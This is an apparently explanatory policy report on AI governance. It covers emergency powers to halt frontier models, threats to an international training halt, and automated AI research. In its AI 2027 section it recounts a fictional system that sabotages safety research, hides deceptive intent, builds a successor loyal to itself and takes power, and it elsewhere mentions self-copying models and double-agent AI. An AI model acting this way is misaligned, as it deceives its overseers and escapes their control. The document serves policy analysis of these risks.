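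The case for legislating early is strongest for harms that happen once and can't be undone, such as the theft of a model's weights, because a law passed afterward can't help. Late AI laws could still help with harms that recur, such as fraud or careless testing.

Mistaken early rules also seem easier to undo than their critics feared. The omnibus amended the AI Act in eight months, although the Centre for Future Generations had worried that the Act would be hard to amend. Colorado replaced its law before the original took effect. President Biden's executive order on AI, which used a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations, lasted about 15 months until Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. But good early rules are just as easy to undo, especially when the companies they restrict lobby against them.

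### Passing the power before the emergency

In the earlier invented example, the point of no return is equally likely to fall at any time from 12 to 48 months away. A law that takes 44 months, like the EU's rules for general-purpose models, would arrive in time in only 11% of cases, even if work began today. One that takes 23 months, like California's two attempts together, would do so in 69% of cases. A power that officials can use within days would nearly always work, if the legislature has already granted it.

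The July version of the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend a lab's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". That would cover training and the lab's own use, which the export-control order of June 2026 could not stop.

The secretary could issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, and it would bind the lab on receipt. Normally the lab would first get a chance to fix the problem, but the secretary could skip this step if there was no time. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and, by default, later models trained largely on its outputs, so the lab couldn't avoid the order by renaming the model.

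A provisional order would lapse after about 45 days. To continue the intervention, the secretary would have to find in writing that the danger exists and issue a final order, which would last 90 days and need new findings for each renewal. The lab could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. Final orders would be public apart from redactions, and each violation could cost the lab up to $10 million a day, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

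These rules fix much of what was wrong with Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic, which gave few reasons and had no end date. They don't remove the risk of abuse, because the courts generally couldn't review a provisional order before a final one replaced it. A secretary with a grudge could therefore shut down a lab's best model for six weeks on weak evidence. Anthropic's draft bill would make the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). This avoids the problem but adds a step in an emergency.

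The legal trigger for intervention can also become outdated. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as one of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The attack on Hugging Face caused no harm on that scale. The secretary could still have argued that the agents might do far worse next time, but a lab's lawyers would have had many counterarguments. A model that quietly did bad work on its successor might never meet the definition, because there would be no single incident. The bill would also make this section the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk, so if the definition proved too narrow, they could not fall back on faster and cruder options such as export controls.

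Officials could also adjust the details of a law without a new vote. The FRONTIER Act would let a new under secretary for AI security raise, but not lower, the thresholds that determine which companies it covers. This would spare small companies as computing gets cheaper. Officials would need the power to lower the thresholds to address Caputo's problem of dangerous models that need less training. But Congress may be reluctant to let an agency extend its own reach, and companies just below the thresholds could not be sure which rules they would face next year.

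A legal power to stop a model is of little use if nobody can carry out the order. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran that would require the largest developers to keep a working means of shutting down their systems. The secretary of homeland security could order its use after certain catastrophic incidents. Labs would have to pay to build and test the shutdown mechanism. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September, which shows why the testing matters.

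A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, also described by Crowell & Moring, would pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public from its risks. Labs would lose any advantage they now get from slow government. The bill would also stop a great deal of harmless work for as long as Congress took to create the agency, and it probably has the least chance of passing.

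## A proposed international halt to AI training, and what would put it out of reach

The pause that Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar want Congress to pass would bind only labs in the United States. To stop labs everywhere from training more capable models, governments would have to agree on a limit and check that nobody was secretly exceeding it. Even people who want such a halt say the political will doesn't exist yet. But governments may want one later, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) examines what could make a halt impossible by then.

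Peter Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a California nonprofit that wants governments to prevent the creation of AI much smarter than people until someone knows how to make it safe. In his paper, he asks whether governments could still halt AI training if they later decided to. He doesn't argue for an immediate halt.

### What governments would have to control

Barnett assumes the regime that he and three colleagues drafted the year before in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Members of a coalition led by the United States and China would ban every training run above $10^{24}$ computing operations. Runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither.

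The limit is low enough that some existing models exceed it. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as many operations as the ban would allow, and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about five times as many. People could keep using both, but nobody could lawfully train another model on that scale. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposed agreements, four of which set a level above which training would be banned. One sets it at $10^{25}$ operations and two at $10^{27}$, a thousand times the MIRI limit. Scher and colleagues prefer the low end of this range because nobody knows how much training it takes to produce a dangerous model.

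To enforce the ban, governments would have to know where the AI chips are. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep the hardware in a monitored data centre. Inspectors would check that the chips were running existing models, not training new ones. Governments would also track new chips from the few factories that make them.

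The coalition would also restrict research, mainly work that makes general-purpose models more capable or lets people train them on scattered chips. Officials would interview researchers about their work. This seems feasible to Scher and colleagues because probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. The United States and China would each verify the other's compliance. If a country refused to join or cheated, the members would first use diplomacy and sanctions, and could then disrupt its AI projects.

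### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Barnett calls a model catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself, if it could substantially help build another model that could, or if someone could modify it to do either. A model that is merely very good at AI research would therefore count, even if it had never harmed anyone. "Dangerous" has this meaning in the table of his fifteen pathways.

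| Pathway | How hard to reverse | What it can directly cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Hardware** | | |
| Governments can't find existing chips | Difficult | Training of a dangerous model |
| Governments can't track new chips | Difficult | Training of a dangerous model |
| Someone defeats the chip monitoring | Reversible | Training of a dangerous model; refusal of inspections |
| **Thresholds** | | |
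| Training spreads over many small sites | Difficult | Training of a dangerous model |
| Training becomes more efficient | Almost impossible | Training of a dangerous model |
| New methods need far less training | Almost impossible | Training of a dangerous model |
| Limits on research fail | Difficult | The other three threshold pathways |
| **Dangerous models** | | |
| Someone trains one | Almost impossible | Both kinds of release below |
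| Its weights get out | Almost impossible | None listed |
| A model that can run without people gets out | Almost impossible | None listed |
| **Politics** | | |
| Society depends on AI or strongly supports it | Difficult | None listed |
| AI companies gain influence | Reversible | None listed |
| States refuse inspections | Reversible | Failure of research limits; training of a dangerous model |
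| Nobody punishes violations | Reversible | Failure of research limits |
| Power spreads to more states, or war breaks out | Difficult | Training of a dangerous model |

Barnett rates five pathways almost impossible to reverse, six difficult and four reversible. These ratings are one researcher's judgments, and he doesn't always seem sure of them. For instance, he rates the spread of untracked chips as difficult to reverse, but writes elsewhere in the paper that it might be effectively irreversible.

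Eight of the other fourteen pathways lead directly to the training of a dangerous model, and others lead there indirectly. If rival states refuse inspections, for example, nobody can rule out secret research programmes, so the limits on research fail and training keeps getting more efficient. Eventually somebody trains a dangerous model on chips that no inspector is watching, and a thief copies the weights. Failures can also reinforce each other. A state that suspects its rival of fooling the chip monitors has less reason to admit inspectors, and without inspectors the monitors are easier to fool.

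For hardware, the number of chips that governments fail to find matters more than their share of the total. If the world had ten million AI chips and governments found 99% of them, the remaining 100,000 could still be enough to train a frontier model. Most AI computing power now sits in relatively few large data centres, which makes the search easier. But smugglers leave no records, and a government that expects a ban may hide chips of its own or refuse to open its military sites. New production is easier to track because few factories can make the chips, and new ways of manufacturing them have historically taken decades to mature.

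A developer could train a model across scattered sites, staying under the limit at each site while exceeding it overall. Barnett cites a 2026 project that trained a 72-billion-parameter model over the internet, among participants who didn't have to trust each other. Governments could respond by limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled developer might disguise that traffic.

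### Why nobody can take back a trained model

A government could order a lab to delete a dangerous model, and the lab might obey, but neither could prove to other countries that every copy was gone. Inspectors can watch someone destroy a disk without knowing whether another copy exists. During training, a lab runs many copies of a model on different machines and regularly saves intermediate versions. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

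Tamper-proof records of every copy wouldn't prove that a model's weights had been deleted, either. An attacker may be able to reconstruct weights from physical traces that chips give off while working, such as their power use, and the lab that owns the chips is best placed to do this. Barnett calls verified deletion an unsolved problem. He thinks inspectors would have to keep monitoring the developer for as long as a copy might exist, and that even this might fail if somebody had taken a copy before the inspectors arrived.

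The monitoring is hard because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. In training, a lab puts trillions of words through the model and repeatedly adjusts its weights. To finish within months, it divides the work among perhaps 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Answering a question only requires holding the finished weights and computing the reply, which a single cluster of a few chips can do.

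Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, have about 1.3 terabytes of memory between them, so a one-terabyte model would just fit. Their regime would catch a lab training such a model in a large data centre but miss someone running a stolen copy on those sixteen chips. To detect the stolen copy, governments would have to find and monitor very small clusters, which would cost more and intrude on far more people.

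If only a few people have the weights, the authorities might still stop the weights from spreading further, though they could never be sure they had. Once thousands of people have downloaded them, it is physically too late. A model that could copy itself between servers and rent its own computers would be even harder to contain. Barnett cites a study by the research organisation RAND of extreme responses, such as setting off electromagnetic pulses at high altitude or shutting down the global internet, and thinks even these might fail.

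### Is a company's influence easier to undo?

Barnett rates the influence of AI companies as reversible, which seems right on its own terms. Voters can elect legislators who ignore the companies, and legislators can break a company up. The influence is then completely gone, since nobody has a hidden copy of it.

But company influence may last long enough to do permanent damage. If lobbying delays a law by two years and a lab trains a dangerous model in the second year, a voter backlash against the company in the third will help very little. In Barnett's scheme, company influence worsens only two other political problems, society's dependence on AI and the refusal of inspections. He should probably have linked it to training as well, because the companies that lobby against limits also train the models.

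The rating also depends on people still being able to change their minds. Barnett notes that companies may use AI systems to win over the public, and that one company has apparently funded an AI-generated news site that attacked its critics. If AI became much better at persuasion, company influence might be as hard to reverse as anything in the table.

Conversely, training a dangerous model may be less final than its rating suggests. A government that trusted its own lab could guard the servers and forbid anyone to run the model, perhaps for years. It would mainly lose the ability to reassure its rivals. That would be a disaster for a treaty, but domestic measures such as a court order or an inspector at the data centre could still work.

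### How quickly a threshold erodes

A compute threshold limits how many operations a developer uses, whereas governments care about what the model can do. As developers find better algorithms and better data, they need fewer operations to reach the same capability. If efficiency improves by a factor of $g$ each year, a capability that needs $C$ operations today will need this many after $t$ years:

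$C_t = \frac{C}{g^t}$

Nobody knows $g$ well. The standard estimate, threefold a year, comes from models of 2012 to 2023 and covers only pretraining. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates, all between about three and four. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the training that follows pretraining. For each of several levels of capability, it measures how fast the least computing used to reach that level fell. The median rate was sixteenfold a year, and a weighted average was about sixtyfold. Its forecast for the following year was twentyfold, with a range from 2 to 200.

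A researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that studies trends in AI, guesses the figure is tenfold, with a range from twofold to fiftyfold, and calls the evidence "pretty shoddy". Labs rarely disclose how much computing power they used, and they may tune their models to do well on the tests.

The table applies three of these rates to a capability that needs $10^{26}$ operations today. The last column assumes that each H100 completes $5 \times 10^{14}$ useful operations a second, about half its maximum.

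| Gain per year | Operations needed after 3 years | Drops below the ban ($10^{24}$) after | Drops below monitoring ($10^{22}$) after | Training time on 16 H100s, 3 years from now |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3-fold | $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ | 4.2 years | 8.4 years | About 15 years |
| 10-fold | $10^{23}$ | 2 years | 4 years | About 5 months |
| 60-fold | $4.6 \times 10^{20}$ | 1.1 years | 2.2 years | About 16 hours |

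At threefold a year, the ban would still cover this capability after three years, and nobody could reach it on a small hidden cluster. At sixtyfold a year, anyone with half a million dollars' worth of chips could by then train the model in less than a day.

Governments could lower the threshold as efficiency improves. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposed treaty whose members would meet at least once a year to review it. But they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. If the limit of 16 H100s were cut by two-thirds each year, it would fall below a single chip within three years, and inspectors would soon have to check home computers. Scher and colleagues want to restrict research mainly for this reason, although they say they dislike the idea.

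Something like this has already happened. In Epoch AI's data, the Chinese open model Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, is nearly as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier. They score 148 and 150 on an index of overall capability. Kimi K2.5 took an estimated $5.8 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, which is below the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$. GPT-5 took about eleven times as many, though that figure is speculative.

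The sixtyfold row probably overstates what small clusters could do, because some improvements help large training runs most. The Epoch AI researcher cites experiments comparing the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. The transformer was about six times as efficient at $10^{15}$ operations and 26 times as efficient at $3 \times 10^{16}$. If that pattern holds generally, someone training in secret on 16 chips would gain much less from new algorithms than the headline rates imply.

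Better data, often produced by a stronger model, may account for much of the rest. DistilBERT, a small language model, kept 97% of the capabilities of the larger model it learned from, with about 3% of the training compute. Under a halt, no stronger models would appear, but developers could still use existing ones to train new models. A University of Chicago team writing for Epoch AI found that the largest algorithmic advances of the past had needed a lot of computing to develop and test. A halt would restrict that computing, so it would probably slow the algorithmic progress that erodes its threshold. A later halt would do less good, because labs would already have made more of the discoveries.

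Negotiating a halt could take years. Barnett points to the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. But the two countries began those talks in 1982 and didn't sign the first treaty until 1991. If the computing needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, it would fall nearly 20,000-fold over nine years. The negotiators would have to agree on how to update the threshold, because the number they started with would be far too high by the end.

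### What stopping one lab would achieve

Correcting one lab is much easier than a worldwide halt, but it may not achieve much if other developers are close behind. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best models with downloadable weights had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. For each day, its researchers took the best open model and found the most recent date when the leading model wasn't clearly better. The average lag was six months under a stricter test that required the open model to have the higher estimated score. For January 2023 to October 2025, they had found an average lag of three months.

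The true gap may be larger. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers have tuned them to the public ones. The leading labs also don't always release their best models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models were about seven months behind on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly.

By these figures, if a government had stopped the leading lab from releasing a dangerous model in early 2026, anyone might have been able to download a comparable one four to six months later. Dario Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is shorter than that, but the EU needed 44 months for its rules on general-purpose models.

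Scher and colleagues make a similar estimate for countries. They think that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If China paused too but no other country did, they think the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

These estimates assume that the followers keep their pace when the leader stops, but some of them learn from the leading models' answers and might slow down without newer ones to copy. The estimates are also averages across capabilities, and open developers may be further behind in the most dangerous ones. Even a few months can be useful. For instance, later open models couldn't exploit the flaws that organisations had already fixed with the help of Mythos 5. Correcting one lab can therefore provide time for a specific task, but it can't replace an agreement that covers the other labs.

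### The case against a halt

Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would have major drawbacks. People would go without useful AI systems, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. A lab such as Anthropic could sell more access to its existing models, but it could no longer promise investors better ones.

A halt would also give governments new powers to track researchers, question them about their work and decide who may own a powerful computer. Howard Lutnick's order against Anthropic showed that an official can restrict a lab without publishing his evidence, and a treaty run by Washington and Beijing might not be more open. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because a superhuman AI could give unrivalled power to whoever builds it, perhaps as few as one to ten people. That reply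 is fair if a private race is the only alternative, but licensing or strict inspection of the largest labs might reduce the danger with much less surveillance. Scher and colleagues also suggest narrow powers and more transparency, which would help if governments respected them.

Whether a halt is worth these drawbacks depends on how likely a catastrophe is. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, and they cite a 2023 survey of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. In that survey, 38% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at everything. Most respondents thought the chance was lower, though, and all the estimates were guesses.

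Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, question whether the dangers of powerful AI outweigh its benefits. They point out that it might prevent a nuclear war or a pandemic, and that new technologies have usually done more good than harm in the long run. They also expect authoritarian states to continue the research if democracies restrict it. That last point is a strong objection to a halt by democracies alone, but a much weaker one to an agreement that China has joined and inspectors can verify.

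### Acting before anyone knows the date

Barnett doesn't say when a halt will become impossible. Nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or what a model will be able to do before a lab has trained it. He thinks that governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it, and he therefore wants them to take some fairly cheap steps early:

- find out where AI chips are, and build tamper-resistant location tracking into new ones;
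- keep chip production concentrated, partly through export controls on the manufacturing equipment;
- pay for research into monitors that can tell training from ordinary use;
- require labs to report capabilities, incidents and stocks of chips, and protect whistleblowers;
- exchange information with China about data centres and AI capabilities.

The steps are much less disruptive than a halt, but they still have drawbacks. Barnett also wants governments to limit direct sales of chips to small buyers and steer those buyers toward renting from large cloud companies. Inspectors would have fewer sites to visit, but universities and start-ups would depend more on a few providers, some of which build competing models.

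Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI also want governments to prepare early, but they think governments should avoid heavy regulation for now and instead spend almost without limit on expertise, reporting rules, whistleblower protection and testing. Recruiting specialists and setting up secure ways to share information takes years, so a government that waits for unmistakable evidence will probably be too late. Winter and Bullock estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to each send one email every few months.

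They want regulators rather than legislators to define which models a law covers. California's vetoed bill SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a leading model. The final training run for its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million. An agency could have changed the $100 million threshold much faster than the legislature.

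Winter and Bullock consider a treaty against frontier AI both bad policy and politically unrealistic, but they argue that even people who want one should support their measures, which could pass sooner. That seems right, since reporting rules and skilled inspectors would also be useful for a halt. But the disagreement is about what happens while governments prepare. Even a well-staffed agency can't retrieve published weights or prove that no hidden copy exists. If Barnett is right about the danger, a government that builds capacity but restrains nobody may have skilled inspectors only after it is too late for them to help.

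Barnett's own steps have nearly the same weakness. They would reduce the time needed to put a halt in place, and chip tracking would keep some options open for longer, but none of them prohibits a lab from training a dangerous model. He writes that a regime that allows any such model may fail to preserve the option of restraint. These steps therefore keep a halt possible only if governments also stop the labs in time, and he can't tell them what the deadline is.

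An argument from unknown thresholds gives no date, so someone could have made it ten years ago or could make it again in ten years. The missing date matters little for preparation, which is useful whether the danger is two years away or ten, but it matters a great deal for the halt. Recommending caution doesn't resolve Collingridge's dilemma, because a government that stops training eight years too early gives up eight years of benefits, while one that stops a month too late may have no way to recover.

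Governments can still measure several of the trends that worry Barnett, such as the number of chips in countries that resist inspection, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of capability, and the size of the largest model trained over the internet. Winter and Bullock favour rules that take effect only when a specified condition is met, and governments could tie such rules to these trends. For example, they could agree now to open negotiations once a cluster of a thousand chips can train a model as capable as today's best. Barnett warns that tests often miss important capabilities, so governments would have to set the condition well short of the danger they fear and accept that it might sometimes trigger unnecessary talks.

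## Automated AI research: how little time might remain, and what is being measured

Peter Barnett couldn't say how long governments have before a halt becomes impossible. That time could shrink if AI systems take over the research and engineering that produce the next AI systems. Passing a law might still take two years, but the labs could make ten years' progress in the meantime.

The best-known attempt to describe this in detail is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American lab, OpenBrain, month by month until a committee has to decide whether to halt the lab's best system.

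### The committee's vote

By September 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of Agent-4, a system that does AI research better than any human. Agent-4 also handles the company's cybersecurity. OpenBrain hasn't released it, and the public doesn't know it exists.

The company's safety researchers find signs that Agent-4 is working against them. When they add random noise to copies of the system, the copies get better at some safety research, as if Agent-4 had been devoting part of its ability to sabotaging that work. Tools that monitor its internal activity also keep detecting thoughts about deception and AI takeover, even during unrelated tasks. But the tools are prone to false alarms, and the evidence is circumstantial.

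In October a whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off when employees protest, much as OpenAI's board gave way to its staff in 2023. The White House instead sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials.

The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. They argue that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project depends on a system they can't trust. Other researchers and executives answer that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent, the leading Chinese lab, is only two months behind. The chief executive proposes extra safety training and monitoring, which would let OpenBrain continue at almost full speed.

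*AI 2027* has two endings. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory through which Agent-4's copies communicate and brings in several dozen outside experts. They question isolated copies, catch them telling contradictory lies, and shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement is easier to understand but slower at research, and by December OpenBrain has lost its lead over DeepCent. OpenBrain still has far more computing power, because the president has made its main American rivals sell it most of theirs.

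In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to let OpenBrain keep using Agent-4, which builds a successor that serves Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. One changed vote would have tied the committee. The American and Chinese AI systems later cooperate to take power from both governments. The point of no return probably comes soon after the committee's decision, long before anyone outside can see a disaster.

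The slowdown ending of AI 2027 seems to understate how hard it would be for the committee to act. Since Agent-4 runs the company's cybersecurity, it might learn of the vote in advance and copy itself elsewhere or influence a member. The committee would have to decide and cut off the shared memory before Agent-4 noticed.

### How much progress fits into a delay

The authors express the speed of OpenBrain's research as a multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, the company improves its algorithms as much in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. They assume that better algorithms account for about half of normal AI progress. The other half comes from more computing power, which AI doesn't speed up. If the multiplier is $m$, total progress therefore runs at roughly this many times its normal speed:

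$s = \frac{1 + m}{2}$

A tenfold multiplier gives 5.5, close to the paper's figure of about five. The table applies the formula to a delay of 84 days, the time it took Australia's government to hear that an OpenAI agent had reached a Medicare portal. A "normal day" is a day of progress without help from AI.

| Date in the scenario | Multiplier | Overall speed | Algorithmic progress in 84 days | Total progress in 84 days |
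| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 126 normal days | 105 normal days |
| January 2027 | 3 | 2 | 252 | 168 |
| March 2027 | 4 | 2.5 | 336 | 210 |
| June 2027 | 10 | 5.5 | 840 | 462 |
| August 2027 | 25 | 13 | 2,100 | 1,092 |
| September 2027 | 50 | 25.5 | 4,200 | 2,142 |

In June 2027, as much algorithmic progress happens during an 84-day delay in telling a government as would happen in 840 days without AI. The last two rows probably overstate the progress made during a delay, because researchers eventually run out of discoveries to make. The paper's example is a field that would reach its limits after five to ten years of ordinary research. At 100 times the speed, it would reach them in 18 to 37 days and then stop.

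Faster research brings forward the latest date at which an intervention can start and still work, which matters most for slow levers. Suppose a lever stops working once models reach a capability that is two years away at the normal pace of research. At 5.5 times that pace, they reach it in 4.4 months. California's SB 53 took 12 months from introduction to taking effect, so a similar law would come too late. Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic worked within five hours, so a similar letter would still be in time.

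Because the multiplier keeps rising, most of the progress comes at the end. If each multiplier in the table holds until the next one, a law begun on 1 January 2027 and in force on 1 October would arrive after 61 months' worth of progress at the normal pace. More than 38 of those months' worth would come in August and September, so a legislator who judged by the pace in spring would badly underestimate the total. Dario Amodei proposes a wait before a new model is allowed to help build the next one. That would hold down the multiplier, which quicker legislation can't do.

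AI 2027 describes events month by month, but its authors are less certain about the dates than that format suggests. They considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median forecasts were later. In the scenario, an AI that can replace the best human programmers arrives in March 2027, whereas Lifland's median for it was 2030. In July 2025 they updated their forecast and moved the median another year and a half later.

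*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) reports estimates from two lab leaders. Sam Altman expects OpenAI to have an automated AI researcher by 2028, and Demis Hassabis said in 2025 that one was "a few years away".

### Institutions that don't speed up

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought illustrate the problem in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) by imagining the last century's history at ten times its speed. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the actual negotiations, later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a very different and much riskier course.

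Technology would speed up, but people wouldn't. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century of normal technological progress in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day.

They want governments to prepare institutions beforehand. Advanced AI might later help with many of the decisions, but some work has to come first, such as reforming slow institutions or agreeing to share power. That agreement is presumably easier to reach while nobody knows who will have the most power. They also recommend removing rules that would stop governments from using advanced AI tools, and keeping data centres spread across several democratic countries.

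Governments might prepare for the wrong thing. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report by a Georgetown University research centre on an expert workshop in July 2025, says the experts disagreed about how likely a dramatic speed-up is. It recommends preparing anyway because the possible risks are extreme. Waiting may also produce worse laws. The Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* does not treat a slowdown lightly, but warns that a public backlash could lead to badly reasoned measures such as broad bans on new data centres.

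### A lead that nobody can close

Faster research could also make one lab too powerful to correct. Ajeya Cotra, who writes the blog Planned Obsolescence, points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been within a few months of each other for the past couple of years. If AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months becomes a much larger gap in capability. For example, a lab that reached the tenfold multiplier three months before its rivals would make 16.5 months of normal progress in that time.

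Cotra expects people to depend more and more on AI for protection against AI. Software companies already need it to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them, and the police and armed forces may eventually need it too. If one lab's AI is far ahead, the state may have to rely on that lab for its defence. A model trained to obey the lab's chief executive could then act like a double agent inside the government. The lab might also keep its best model to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the American military, and a court order would then do little to restrain the lab.

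Cotra proposes requiring labs to let anyone buy access to any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, with controls to stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly training them otherwise. A third party would verify compliance with both requirements. Another option is to keep several labs level, but she thinks this would be hard to arrange and would leave each lab less time for safety work.

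The first remedy would bring hidden models under laws that apply only when a lab puts a model on the market, such as the EU's AI Act. But it could be dangerous if labs responded by releasing all their models. Forcing OpenAI to sell GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had held back as unreliable, would have done little good. The rule makes more sense if labs must also stop using any model they can't safely sell. The second remedy requires somebody to check what a model has actually learned to obey. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain can't even check whether its models have learned to obey its own instructions.

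Many researchers share Cotra's expectation that labs may keep such models to themselves. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from labs, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen expected labs or governments to increasingly reserve systems with advanced coding or research skills for internal use. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

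The interviewees were less united on whether labs would release models that can speed up AI research. Of the 20 who took a clear position, half expected labs to keep the models internal and a fifth expected a release. Those who expected secrecy mostly mentioned competitors and the shortage of computing power. Others thought labs would need the revenue, and a start-up founder said they have to raise another $20 billion every year. The study invited 182 people and found some of its 25 interviewees through personal contacts, so these numbers are weak evidence about the whole field. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the labs.

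Cotra's argument depends on one lab pulling ahead. Several companies seemed to be competing for the lead at the start of 2026, so the AI Futures Project wrote a variant of its *AI 2027* scenario. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) puts OpenBrain's two strongest rivals only one month behind. That lead would still amount to 5.5 months of normal progress at a tenfold multiplier, though rivals that close would probably speed up almost as soon as the leader did.

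### What could slow the research down

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and faster thinking doesn't give them more of it. Even in *AI 2027*, 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a human, improve algorithms only about 50 times as fast as people would, because they have to wait for experiments. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) adds that self-improvement might stall because labs can't produce adequate feedback and evaluations quickly enough. Physical work, such as making better chips, would also slow it.

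For now, people are a bottleneck too. AI agents at Anthropic have worked more hours than its employees since March 2026, but they spend about 80% of their session time waiting for a person, according to Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the constraint. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science. If AI does a share $p$ of the work in no time and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

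$\frac{1}{1 - p}$

If AI did 26% of the work instantly, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, AI would have to do 90% of the work. The work left to humans is the bottleneck, but a lab can remove it by checking less of what its AI does. One professor told Field and colleagues that once people slow things down, "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means." Competition gives labs a reason to cut human review, so it can't be relied on to keep progress slow.

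*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham and eight other economists, examines whether the feedback from better AI to faster research could become self-sustaining. The paper does not find that this has already happened, but a summary by two of the economists, published by METR (2026), says they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They didn't find overwhelming evidence that a shortage of data, computing power or experiments would limit it. The largest uncertainty is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms.

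States also control the places where the research happens, which is a good reason to doubt that faster research would make every intervention too slow. A lab needs buildings, chips and a great deal of electricity, and police can enter a data centre or cut its power within hours, however fast the AI inside is working. One lab researcher told Field and colleagues that if a lab kept such a system to itself, the American government would intervene and "the FBI would raid them".

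Officials would still have to learn of the danger and agree to act. In *AI 2027*, the officials on the Oversight Committee could stop Agent-4, and a vote or two decides whether they do. Cutting the power wouldn't affect copies stored elsewhere. And if the armed forces already depended on the lab's models, as Cotra fears, the government might still be physically able to stop the lab but no longer willing to.

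### What the labs report about themselves

Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed figures. Its R&D Automation Index runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a task, to AL5, where AI works alone. At AL4, Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and Anthropic counts this as Claude "leading" the work. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led under 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. Claude did none of the measured work at AL5.

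To produce the index, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records and Slack messages, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels, so Anthropic's own product rated a sample that Anthropic chose. *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) notes that Anthropic thinks other labs could produce the same index and have outsiders validate it.

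Two readings are too few for a forecast. If the share of work that Claude leads keeps growing by about 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach 90% in late November 2027. If it follows an S-shaped curve, as the spread of new technologies often does, it will reach 90% in February 2027. Counting from December 2026, that leaves about a year in the first case and two months in the second.

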